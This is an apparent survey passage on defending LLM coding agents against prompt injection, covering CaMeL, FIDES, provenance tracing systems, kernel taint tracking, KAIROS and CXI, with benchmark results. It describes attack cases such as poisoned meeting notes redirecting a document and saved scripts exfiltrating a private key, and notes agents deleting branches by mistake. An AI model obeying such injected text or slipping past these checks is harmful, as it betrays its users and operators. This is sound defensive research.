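Researchers at Google DeepMind found another gap in the pattern. Willison (2025) retells their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can get it to return a different one. The assistant then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

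*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an injection as successful if the agent makes a call outside the plan or if the injection corrupts a value the plan uses. Splitting the models prevents the extra call but not the corrupted value.

This gap matters more for a coding agent, because a value in its plan may be a program rather than just data like an address. If the plan is to have the quarantined model write a test script and then run it, an attacker who controls the script can run their own code without changing the plan.

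DeepMind's answer, CaMeL (2025), has the privileged model write the plan from the user's request alone, as a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values were derived from which others. Each value carries tags that record where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, though the word usually means an unforgeable permission. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy for that tool. A policy for sending email might require a trusted recipient, in which case the interpreter would stop and ask the user about the address from the notes.

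According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these policies are small Python functions. Someone has to write and maintain them. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that CaMeL's guarantees depend on each policy being correct and complete.

CaMeL also completes fewer tasks. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, ran it on the AgentDojo tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. No attacks succeeded, compared with 41.5% against an unprotected agent, but the share of tasks completed fell from 61.9% to 30.9%. (They allowed CaMeL fewer retries than usual, which they say cost it about four points.)

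Much of this kind of loss may come from checking values. Girrens and Wang built an agent, SPA, that also writes its whole plan before using any tool. When they added label checks on the data moving through the plan, attacks fell to zero, but completed tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Completed tasks fell mainly because many legitimate tasks need to pass outside data to a consequential tool, such as when the user really does want the document sent to the address in the notes.

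### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes both designs among its six patterns. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
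| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data | The contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
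| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing the text, and another reads it without tools | The values in the variables |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | The model writes a program from the request, and the program handles the data | The values in the program, within its policies |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | The query |

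The paper applies these patterns to ten kinds of application. For a software engineering agent, it uses only the dual LLM. In the safest version of that design, a quarantined model turns outside code and documentation into a formal list of functions, under strict rules such as a limit of 30 characters per name. The coding model sees only this list, so it loses all the explanations and examples. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a commentary on the paper, doubts that even this is safe, because a 30-character function name may be long enough to suggest something destructive.

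### Which tasks an agent can plan in advance

Costa and colleagues give a definition that helps explain why coding is so difficult for these designs. A task is data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls, with one final response, solves it whatever the data turns out to contain. Let *D* be the set of possible starting states of the data, and let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data is *d*. The task is data-independent if

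⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taking the intersection over every *d* in *D*.

A task is data-independent if at least one sequence of actions works whatever the data contains. If no such sequence exists, the task is data-dependent, and the agent has to learn something about the data before it can choose its actions. Some data-independent tasks also need a quarantined model to process text, for example to write a summary.

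Coding work includes all of these:

| Kind of task | Examples |
|---|---|
| Data-independent | Run the tests and save the log; publish a release the maintainer has already chosen |
| Data-independent, with a quarantined model | Draft release notes; label an issue; review a pull request and post the review |
| Data-dependent | Fix a bug; repair a failing build; resolve a conflict between two edits; follow a setup guide |

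An agent can do the tasks in the first two rows without its planning model reading a stranger's text. This protects the agent's choice of actions but not the quality of the result. In the GitInject tests, an attacker got a reviewer to miss a security flaw, and a quarantined reviewer could make the same mistake.

Most uses of coding agents fall in the last row. Following a setup guide is an extreme case, because the guide itself lists the actions to take. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls tasks like this a fundamental limitation of keeping planning strictly separate from data.

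### How FIDES decides what to hide

FIDES, the full system that Costa and colleagues built on the basic loop, hides less than the original dual-LLM pattern does. It puts a tool's result in a variable only if showing the result would make a trusted context untrusted.

When a result arrives, FIDES compares the label on each part with the label on the context. If an issue's number and date come from GitHub and have the label T, the model sees them as ordinary text. The title and body have the label U, so the model sees only the names of the two variables that hold them, and the context stays T.

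The model can use a hidden value in three ways:

- It can pass the variable to a tool. FIDES fills in the contents just before the call and keeps their original label.
- It can ask a quarantined model a question about the variable. The answer goes into a new variable.
- It can open the variable and read it, which makes the context untrusted from then on.

When values are passed as variables, a trusted install call can take an untrusted package name from the issue. A policy can treat a call and its arguments separately. For example, it can allow untrusted text in the body of a message but require a trusted recipient.

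FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because its agent can open a variable, while CaMeL's plan can't depend on what its tools return. A FIDES agent can do all its trusted work first, then read the untrusted text once it has no more consequential calls to make.

### Letting a yes or no through

FIDES lets the planning model learn one fact about an issue without opening the whole issue. The planning model specifies the type of answer it wants from the quarantined model, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The software that generates the answer can enforce that type, so the quarantined model can't return anything else, even if an attacker controls it completely.

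Costa and colleagues add the type to the label. Types have an order based on how much information they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

An answer might then have the label (U, yes/no), meaning that it is untrusted but can only be yes or no. A policy can let the agent take consequential actions after reading an answer with this label, but not after reading one labeled (U, free text). This is endorsement by type, in which the operator decides in advance to accept any answer of a certain form without checking whether it is true.

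In one of the paper's examples, a user wants the agent to create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting. The agent has the quarantined model check the email for such a request, then reads the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the agent has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable and passes that variable to the calendar. The planning model never reads the email, but an attacker who wrote it could still choose the event's time and guests.

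A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but twenty of them can give an attacker 20 bits, enough to select any one of about a million outcomes. Even one bit can do harm. In the earlier status-file example, an agent that asked only "Is this bug serious?" would still let a stranger's comment decide whether the release went out. Limiting the answer's type keeps new instructions out of the planning model's context, but it doesn't make the answer correct.

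### How well FIDES worked

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks in 2025, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, a reasoning model. Both models are now far behind the best ones.

No injection succeeded against FIDES when the policy checks were on. Without them, 21 did, compared with 152 against the basic loop. Hiding text had removed most of the danger, but the model could still open a variable and follow instructions inside it. The zero result is limited because the policies did not check the arguments of tool calls. The team also did not count attacks that changed some text, such as a summary, without changing the agent's actions or leaking data.

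The checks blocked more useful work in the basic loop than in FIDES. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic loop under the same checks. It did better on office, banking and messaging tasks but worse on travel, where it completed 41% and the basic loop 73%. Many of the travel tools accepted an untrusted context, so hiding text helped little there, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, FIDES's average lead grew to 16 points.

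With the checks turned off, hiding text from the model lowered FIDES's task completion rate by 6.3 points with o1 and 23.7 points with GPT-4o, compared with the basic loop. The stronger model, o1, was much better at working with text it couldn't see.

The experiment did not test endorsement by type. The team left enforced answer types out because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues later repeated the comparison with newer models in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed without breaking a policy or asking a person for approval. The table also includes PRUDENTIA, the team's extension of FIDES.

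| Model | Basic loop with checks | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

FIDES beat the basic loop by 11 to 15 points with every model. With GPT-5, hiding text no longer seemed to reduce the number of tasks completed. When a person could approve any blocked call, FIDES finished 78.9% of tasks and the basic loop 72.3%. The replication is useful but not independent, since most of the researchers also worked on FIDES.

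PRUDENTIA tells the model about the labels and policies and makes it justify opening a variable. It can also ask the user to endorse a document before reading it. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed about 7 human decisions across all the tasks it completed, compared with 41 for FIDES.

The team did not test with real people and assumed that users would stop any harmful action. But most of the Claude Code testers who saw a dangerous command approved it. A mistaken endorsement could be worse than a mistaken approval, because it makes every instruction in the document trusted at once.

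The extra steps also cost money. With GPT-4o, the average task cost 0.4 to 1.1 cents in the basic loop, 1.5 to 3.3 cents in FIDES and 3.9 to 6.3 cents in PRUDENTIA, depending on the kind of task.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers can use FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. FIDES hides untrusted results by default and so far works only in Python. If a developer forgets to label a result, FIDES treats it as trusted according to the announcement, but as untrusted according to Microsoft's documentation. If the announcement is right, one missing label on the tool that reads issues would make FIDES treat a stranger's text as trusted.

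In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts GitHub issues and can also correct typos in the project's files. The developer has turned hiding off, so the agent reads each issue directly. The policy then blocks it from writing to any file without a person's approval. This stops an attacker from rewriting the project, but it also stops the agent from correcting a typo that an honest user reports.

### Fixing a bug without reading the report

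The failing-test example has the same difficulty, because no model can write the right fix without reading the project's files. If the files are trusted, FIDES can show them to the planning model and hide only the issue. The model can then run the failing test, read the error and perhaps find the bug without the commenters' help. But if the harness treats a public repository's files as untrusted, as Microsoft and GitHub's server does, FIDES hides the source code too. The model must then either read the code and lose its trusted context, or give up.

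Two experiments tested agents that could read a project's code but not the bug report. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from open-source projects.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested the idea missing from FIDES's evaluation. A quarantined agent reads the report, explores a copy of the project and fills in a form that accepts only numbers and choices from fixed lists, such as the type of bug, the number of the suspect file and the lines to look at. A planning agent that sees the form but not the report writes three possible plans. Another model, which has seen the report, picks the best plan and returns only its number. The privileged agent then carries out that plan on a clean copy of the project.

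Without this protection, the agent fixed 68.3% of 180 bugs but followed 98.9% of the injected instructions, which told it to create an unrelated file. With the protection, it followed none of them and fixed 45.0% of the bugs. The researchers attribute the lower fix rate to the explanations in bug reports, which don't fit into a form.

They acknowledge that an attacker can still mislead the agent by getting the quarantined agent to fill in the form wrongly. The result also depends on the project's own files being free of malicious instructions. A number can't contain an instruction, but it can direct the privileged agent to a file that does. In the failing-test example, where an outsider edited the build script last spring, a malicious bug report could point the agent to that script.

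Hu and colleagues allowed a little free text through instead. One agent reads the report and sends hints of up to 100 characters to another agent, which can edit the project but can't see the report. The first agent also sees what the second has done so far, so each hint only has to help with the next step. A separate check tries to block hints that look like injections.

| Agent | Bugs fixed, out of 232 | Injected instructions obeyed |
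|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Split, with no communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Split, with short hints | 62.5% | 0.0% |

The agent without hints failed every time partly because it didn't know which bug to fix. In the failing-test example, the maintainer would at least have said which test was failing. Even so, the comparison shows that the agent needed little outside text to do as well as an unprotected one. Running both agents cost about twice as much.

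This design protects less than a form that accepts only numbers and choices, because a hint of 100 ordinary keyboard characters can carry about 657 bits. When Hu and colleagues designed an attack for this system, they could always make the first agent copy a malicious hint, and the second agent obeyed in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. None of those 11 attacks worked again when retried five times, so success seems to depend partly on chance. An attacker who can file many issues could keep trying. The researchers say their design has no formal guarantee.

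Hints also bring back the labelling problem, because the first hint makes the second agent's context untrusted. To keep that context labelled as trusted, the operator would have to endorse all hints under 100 characters, including the ones that worked for the attacker.

A coding agent could instead treat the whole fix as a hidden value. The quarantined model would read the issue and the source code and write a patch, which the harness would store in a variable with the label U. The harness would apply the patch in its tightest isolation tier, run the tests there and report to the planning model only whether they passed. The planning model could request another attempt without reading untrusted text, and its commands would stay trusted. But an attacker who influenced the patch could make the tests pass without fixing the bug, or fix the bug and add a backdoor. Someone or something would have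 to examine the code before it left the sandbox.

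## Can the origin of an action be traced through a model and into saved files?

Most bug fixes need a model that has read the bug report, so the conservative rule for combining labels marks nearly all of that model's output as untrusted. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) suggests how often such a rule is wrong. It examined 353 pairs of an input and a sensitive operation in programs that pass the input through a language model and may then use the result in the operation. The input reached the operation in only 110 pairs, so a rule that marks everything as untrusted would have raised a false alarm for the other 243, or 69%.

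If a harness could tell which texts had influenced a command, it could use a looser isolation tier for commands that no untrusted text had influenced. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem and concludes that for now a system can only give a model's output the labels of all the model's inputs.

### Measuring influence by removing text

One way to define influence is to compare what the model does with a passage and without it. Let *C* be the context, *x* a passage in it and *a* an action. The influence of *x* on *a* is the fall in the probability of *a* when the harness removes *x*:

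*I*(*x*) = P(*a* | *C*) − P(*a* | *C* without *x*)

This measure is counterfactual because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If the agent in the failing-test example runs the install command 90% of the time after reading the comment and 5% of the time without reading it, the comment's influence is 0.85.

The measure can fail badly when two passages make the same suggestion. Suppose two comments on the issue each recommend the install command, with these invented probabilities:

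| What the model reads | Probability that it runs the command |
|---|---|
| Both comments | 0.90 |
| Only the first | 0.88 |
| Only the second | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

Removing one comment at a time gives each an influence of 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, but removing both gives a combined influence of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A harness that ignored any influence below 0.10 would therefore ignore both comments and run a stranger's command in the loose tier. An attacker could cause this by posting from two accounts, and it could also happen by accident when two honest users agree.

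Testing every combination of passages would reveal the problem, but *n* passages have 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is more than a million for 20 comments. To choose a tier, the harness needs only the test that removes all the outsiders' text at once. That test would find the full 0.85 without identifying the comment responsible. It would probably also clear the second run of the maintainer's build script, which the agent would have run anyway. But a script that reproduces the reported bug depends on the report even if every commenter was honest, so it would stay in the tight tier.

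The probabilities are also hard to measure. A harness that can't read them directly has to estimate them by running the model many times. A fall from 0.90 to 0.05 would be obvious after ten runs, but measuring the difference between 0.90 and 0.88 to within two percentage points takes about 1,900 runs with each context. A model also rarely writes the same script twice, so the harness needs a way to determine whether two different scripts are the same action.

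*GIF* (2026) measures a passage's influence without removing any text. It slightly changes the numbers that represent the passage inside the model, then measures how much the probabilities of the possible outputs shift. A policy can compare the size of this shift with a threshold. The method requires access to the model's internals, and a small change to one of two matching comments might still have little effect.

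### Writing the reply again

Permissive information-flow analysis, an early method by Siddiqui and colleagues, uses estimates of influence more cautiously. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the system estimates which messages influenced the model's reply, then has the model write a new reply using only those messages. The new reply is about as useful as the original, and its label is the join of those messages' labels.

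Writing the reply again protects against mistakes in the estimate. If the system wrongly dropped both comments in the example, the model would recommend the install command only 5% of the time. The agent might lose a helpful suggestion, but the harness would not give a stranger's suggestion a trusted label. The untrusted messages still have some influence, because they can affect which other messages the system keeps.

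### Three systems that trace actions to their sources

Later systems estimate influence across a whole session, mostly by asking a language model.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) requires the agent's own model to report, for each argument of a tool call, which earlier text the value came from and whether the model copied, derived or invented it. A classifier trained on earlier sessions uses these reports to allow the call, block it or mark it as doubtful. *Agent-Sentry* resolves some doubtful calls with a list of familiar values and has a second language model judge the rest against the user's request.

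An attacker who has manipulated the model may also have caused it to report the wrong sources for its data. Agent-Sentry therefore checks some of the sources the model reports. For example, if the model attributes an address to the user, the software looks for the same address in the untrusted text. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that such checks reduce the need to trust the model's reports but do not remove it.

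*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate model to read the session so far and identify the prompts and tool results that led to each new call. AgentArmor builds a graph from the model's output, combines labels along the graph's links and blocks calls that break a policy. The separate model has to read the attacker's text too, so the attacker can try to mislead it.

NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) present in *Ghost in the Agent*, examines the log after the agent has finished. To connect an untrusted source with a later call, it looks for any of these signs:

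- A unique marker, which NeuroTaint added to the source, appears in the call.
- The call shares wording with the source.
- The call has a similar meaning to the source.
- The call has a similar meaning to one fragment of a long source.

If it finds none, it prompts a language model to predict whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained neutral text. This is the counterfactual test from above, but without rerunning the agent.

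NeuroTaint tests one source at a time. If the agent needed both of two sources to make a call, both tests can detect the influence. If either source would have been enough, as with the two matching comments, both tests can miss it. The search for shared wording would probably still catch a copied install command, but it would not help if the comments had only persuaded the agent to run the maintainer's release script.

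The systems' published results are hard to compare, because they measure different things.

| | Agent-Sentry | AgentArmor | NeuroTaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as the truth | Whether an injected attack succeeded | Whether an injected attack succeeded | Whether the test's designers meant the source to influence the call |
| Missed | 3.2% of attacks; 9.1% on unfamiliar tasks | 7% of attacks | 13 of 200 influences (6.5%) |
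| False alarms | 3.6% of harmless sessions; 35.6% on unfamiliar tasks | 2% of harmless cases | 16 of 200 scenarios without influence (8%) |
| Running cost | 0.07 seconds added per session | 20.9 seconds in total, about 70% of it building the graph | 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, after the agent finishes |
| Adaptive attacker tried | No | No | No |

(The AgentArmor error rates are for GPT-4o across nine kinds of attack. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it missed 15% of attacks and raised false alarms in 8% of harmless cases.)

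### How far to trust these results

Agent-Sentry and AgentArmor have good results at stopping attacks, but their tests don't check whether they identified the right source. A system can block an attack even after tracing it to the wrong message. That may be good enough for a filter, but a harness that assigns tiers by origin must also identify the origin of harmless commands correctly.

The Agent-Sentry abstract reports that the system blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of harmless sessions. Those figures come from a version tested on the same sessions the researchers had used to fit its rules. When they tested it on separate sessions, it blocked 93.2% of attacks and allowed 87.1% of harmless sessions. The trained classifier did much worse on harmless sessions in the unfamiliar tasks in the table than in the team's own benchmark. Its GitHub agent could complete only 53.9% of the unfamiliar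 tasks without being blocked. Legitimate work on GitHub often uses values from issues, where attacks also arrive.

Tracking provenance may have added little accuracy. On the team's own benchmark, the second language model alone blocked 95.4% of attacks and allowed 98.0% of harmless sessions, close to the full system's 96.8% and 96.4%. The main gain was speed, since the full system consults that model for only 3.1% of decisions. Sequeira and Iqbal also argue that relying on a model alone would be fragile, and the model's results fell sharply when they gave it a less carefully written prompt.

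In its main comparison, AgentArmor cut the attack success rate from 41% to 3%, while task completion fell from 73% to 72%. It was weakest against plain instructions placed in the text, where it caught 40% of the successful attacks with GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues explain that in these cases the user had told the agent to follow the text, so AgentArmor treated it as trusted, as Randori did with the altered payment file.

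NeuroTaint's test is the most relevant here because it checks whether influence occurred. Cai and colleagues built 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, half with influence and half without, and ran each five times. A scenario counted as flagged only if NeuroTaint flagged it in at least three runs. NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 influences that left no text in the call.

However, it wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the agent's output was merely about the same subject as the untrusted source. This would be a serious weakness in a coding agent, because a bug report and an independently written test for that bug are always about the same subject. The policies for safe scenarios also required a much closer match in meaning, 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60, which probably reduced false alarms.

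The same test included a version of FIDES, which missed 92 of the 200 influences and raised 106 false alarms. But it flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, so some of the gap may come from how the researchers connected it to the frameworks.

None of the three teams tested an attacker who adapts to the defence. Sequeira and Iqbal tried three wordings of the injected text, and their defence blocked 91% to 92% of attacks with each. This suggests that the defence withstands simple rewording, but an attacker who knew the design could target the model's reports about its sources.

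NeuroTaint also produces its results after the commands have run, so they can't be used to choose the commands' isolation tier. They could still help an operator investigate an incident or decide which of the agent's files to keep.

### Summaries, memory and sub-agents

Influence becomes harder to trace as text passes through more hands, even if all of them belong to the same agent.

When a long session outgrows the model's context, the model can summarise the earlier messages and continue from the summary. If the harness labels the summary as the model's own work, it will treat any stranger's suggestion in the summary as trusted. The safe rule is to give the summary the combined label of everything it replaced, so one untrusted comment can keep the context untrusted long after the comment is gone.

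Searching for the comment's text becomes less reliable each time the model rewrites it. NeuroTaint found all 45 influences when the call still shared wording with the source, but only 35 of 42 when the meaning had passed through several rewritings.

Long-term memory carries text from one session to another. Suppose the agent reads a comment about how the project publishes releases, then saves a note about it. Three days later the maintainer asks for a release, and the agent finds the note. If the harness kept its labels only for the first session, the note now looks like the agent's own knowledge, with no label tracing it to the comment.

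To avoid this, the harness has to store the label with the note, somewhere the agent can't edit. NeuroTaint saves its labels and its graph between sessions, and found 28 of 30 influences that crossed between sessions or agents. The version of FIDES in the same test found five. Girrens and Wang's agent, SPA, also keeps a label on every item it saves. When SPA retrieves an item, it joins the stored label with the label on the decision to retrieve it. If a stranger's text determined which note the agent looked up, the retrieved note counts as untrusted even if the maintainer wrote it.

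A sub-agent is a second agent that does part of the work in its own context and reports back. In the failing-test example, the main agent might send a sub-agent to read the issue. If the harness labels the report by its sender, it treats the report as trusted even though the issue is not. A stranger who wrote the issue could then influence the main agent through the report. The report should have the combined label of everything the sub-agent read, and the harness has to pass that label along with the text.

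Even a complete record of what influenced an action doesn't show that the action was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, separates the evidence that supports a decision from whatever caused it. A false note in memory can cause a release without supporting it. None of the benchmarks it catalogued tests the complete chain of provenance, and few systems protect their records against tampering. The survey found works by following citations, so it may have missed some.

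### When the sandbox ends but the file remains

Code saved to disk creates a similar gap. Suppose the agent reads the issue, the harness correctly puts the agent's next commands in the tightest tier, and one of those commands saves a script in the project folder. The sandbox has to allow this because editing the project is the agent's job.

The sandbox restricts the process that writes the script, but its restrictions don't stay with the file. A trusted tool outside the sandbox, such as the maintainer's editor or build system, later treats the script as an ordinary project file and runs it with the maintainer's full access. Security researchers have found weaknesses of this kind in several coding agents.

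A stronger sandbox would not have helped, because the script never had to break out. The harness needs a label that stays on the file and applies to whatever process later runs it. Programs can fail to copy the Mark of the Web, but an operating system can enforce labels itself, since programs have to go through it to open files and start other programs.

### Following files from inside the kernel

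Researchers have built operating systems that record which processes read and wrote which files since at least 2006. ActPlane, a system by Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), applies the idea to AI agents and can also stop actions. It runs inside the Linux kernel and works as follows:

1. An operator or an agent writes rules that name sources, such as a file or a network address.
2. A process that reads from a source gets that source's label.
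3. Any file the process writes gets the label too.
4. The label passes to any process that later reads or runs the file, and to any process it starts.
5. When a labelled process attempts something that a rule forbids, the kernel blocks it or kills the process.

With a suitable rule, the maintainer's build tool would pick up the script's label by running the script, and the kernel could then refuse the tool network access. The agent can add its own rules but can't weaken those the operator loaded before the agent started.

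The kernel can track files much better than it can track how information influences a model. It can detect that the agent connected to GitHub, but ActPlane doesn't inspect the content that arrives, so it can't distinguish a stranger's comment from the maintainer's or determine which one influenced the model. It therefore has to label the whole agent process and everything the process writes from then on. Because those labels stay on the disk, over-tainting no longer ends with the session.

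Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh process when labels build up, so that it doesn't inherit them, but an attacker would also want to clear those labels. ActPlane doesn't let an agent remove safety labels set by a higher authority, so an operator who wants origin labels to last should set them at that level. ActPlane also keeps its labels in the kernel's memory, where they would not survive a restart on their own, and they can't follow a file uploaded to another machine.

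To test ActPlane, the researchers took 38 rules from real projects, such as running the tests before committing a change. They had an AI agent write 190 recorded sessions, of which 114 broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three defences that examine prompts or tool calls detected 34% to 40%. Those three caught almost none of the violations in which the forbidden action happened inside another program.

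ActPlane also interfered wrongly in 18 of the 76 sessions that followed the rules, nearly always because a rule was too broad. The agent that wrote the sessions didn't know about the defences, so nobody was trying to evade them. Most of the rules concern good working habits, so the test is better evidence about following actions through scripts than about recognising an attacker's code.

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane made a recorded agent session 1.9% slower and compiling the Linux kernel 6.5% slower. The largest slowdown in these tests was 8.4%, which would be hardly noticeable in a harness that already starts a sandbox for each command.

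### Holding files until their effects are visible

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the labels outside the agent's environment. The agent runs in a microVM, and a monitor on the host handles every change to the project folder and every network request. A tool call and a script that the agent wrote earlier look the same to this monitor, because both produce file operations and requests.

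Kairos gives each file the combined label of everything the agent had read before writing it. This prevents untrusted text from becoming trusted by passing through a file, even across sessions. Kairos applies a narrower test to values that control an action, such as the address of a request. Such a value counts as trusted only if the same value, ignoring capitals and spaces, appeared in a trusted source.

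The narrower test avoids some over-tainting, since an agent can read a stranger's comment and still use an address from the maintainer's request. It assumes the agent doesn't deliberately disguise values. It also can't distinguish an attacker's value from an identical trusted one, so if a comment persuades the agent to send something to the maintainer's usual server, the test accepts the address.

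When the policy can't decide, Kairos holds the change and lets the agent continue. The agent sees its new file, but it isn't in the real project yet. In the paper's example, a setup guide gets the agent to add a script that will run automatically at a later step. Kairos holds the script. When the agent reaches that step, the script runs inside the microVM and tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks the request, and a separate language model that reviews held changes discards the script.

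This is a good way to deal with saved code, because the monitor can see what a script does before the maintainer's tools can run it. However, it works only if the script misbehaves during the session. If the script misbehaves only on the maintainer's own machine, the reviewer would have much less evidence.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of tasks when there was no attack, about the same as without Kairos. But when the researchers made Kairos refuse everything that the policy couldn't approve, the agent completed only 42.7%. About half of the tasks it completed therefore depended on the reviewing model, which reads untrusted text and can make mistakes.

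Hempel and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker, a language model that rewrote each injection over six rounds. It succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The attacker could see only whether each attempt had worked, so someone who knew the policy might do better. Most of the remaining successes involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to act on a document, a situation that also caused problems for AgentArmor.

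Holding changes can also disrupt legitimate work. On a set of more open-ended tasks, an agent under attack completed 37.1% with Kairos and 55.5% with no defense, because later steps sometimes depended on a change that Kairos was still holding. Monitoring takes about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request, plus the time for any calls to the reviewing model.

The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers had to replace the microVM's boundary with an adapter. The attacks therefore tested the policy and the reviewer, but not how well labels stay on real files.

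Even if a label is never lost by accident, someone eventually has to remove it. If the agent fixes the failing test and the maintainer merges the fix, the project's own build will include code that the issue influenced. Keeping the label would put every future build in the tightest isolation tier. Removing it endorses the code as trusted, and that endorsement is only as reliable as the maintainer's review.

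## Is it better to judge what the code would do than where it came from?

A harness can check what a command would do against what the operator asked for, instead of tracing where the command came from. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a debugging request, which might authorise the agent to read the repository, edit a test and run code in a sandbox, but not to deploy anything or change credentials.

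In the failing-test example, the maintainer asked only for a fix. The harness would block the release script whether a stranger's comment had recommended it or the model had thought of it unprompted. Origin labels would treat the two cases differently, although the maintainer would get the same unwanted release in both.

Agents make mistakes even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's internal log of these mistakes includes an agent that deleted a project's remote branches after misreading an instruction, and another that attempted migrations on a production database. Claude Code now roughly checks the effects of an agent's actions by default on most plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier examines each tool call and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in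 a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Matching execution to intent

Qu and colleagues compare an agent to a compiler, which translates a program into instructions a machine can run. A correct compiler preserves the program's meaning, and an agent should likewise preserve the user's intent as it turns a request into actions. They call this intent-to-execution integrity, and it has four requirements. Two are their rules that an action must trace back to a user and that a tool must do only what it declares. The other two concern data and judgment:

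- Data flow integrity: data goes only where its source permits.
- Judgment integrity: irrelevant persuasion in the data does not change the agent's decisions.

For judgment integrity, let *J*(*q*, *d*) be the agent's decision given a request *q* and outside data *d*. Let *δ* be text that an attacker adds without changing the right answer. The requirement is

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where ⊕ means adding the text to the data. For example, empty praise for a package in a comment should not make the agent more likely to choose it.

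Qu and colleagues examined eleven defences, and none fully met all four requirements. CaMeL fully met the requirements for instructions and data flow, but neither of the other two. Checking effects helps most with instructions and tools, because a harness can refuse a forbidden effect whether a comment prompted it or a tool attempted it secretly. It helps much less with judgment, because a bad decision can lead to an action the request allows.

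### Authority laundering

Agents often need information from outsiders to do their jobs. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a system that lets an agent use this information without letting the information grant permissions. The paper calls it "authority laundering" when text that should only be evidence ends up choosing, approving or triggering a privileged action. For example, an agent can use a test log to find out which file failed, but the log should not be able to mark a change as approved.

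Checking the format of a tool call doesn't prevent this. If the call has a field for approval, a model can copy the word "approved" into it from a stranger's comment. The value passes the format check even though nobody with authority approved the action. In all 192 of the paper's test cases, a system that checked only the format let an unauthorised action run.

CXI still uses provenance, but applies it to each part of an action separately. It counts both copied words and influence on the choice of tool.

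### From proposal to execution

CXI puts a gate in front of every tool that can change something. The gate is ordinary software outside the model, and it handles each proposed action in order:

1. Canonical action: the gate rewrites the proposal in a standard form, which records the tool, its arguments, the current state of the project and the version of the policy.
2. Authority for each field: every field that affects the outcome needs a value that the operator's policy authorises. Outside text can supply a value only if trusted code, called a validator, has checked it for that particular field.
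3. Exact effect: if a program will interpret part of the action, as it would a patch, a validator works out the resulting effect and authorises only that.
4. Permission to run: the gate finds a capability that allows this action in this task, and uses it up. A repeat or retry needs its own permission.
5. Execution: the tool runs exactly the action that passed the earlier steps. If anything has changed since, the gate refuses it.

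The second step resembles FIDES's endorsement by output type but is narrower in scope. For instance, a file path from a test log can fill the path field but can't determine which command runs.

The third step exists because some text causes actions when a program receives it. A patch changes the project, a shell command starts other programs, and an install hook is a script that runs when its package is installed. If the gate treated these as plain data, an attacker could hide the real action inside an argument to a permitted tool. A log line quoted in a comment normally does nothing, but if a bot later reads the comment, CXI treats the line as untrusted input again.

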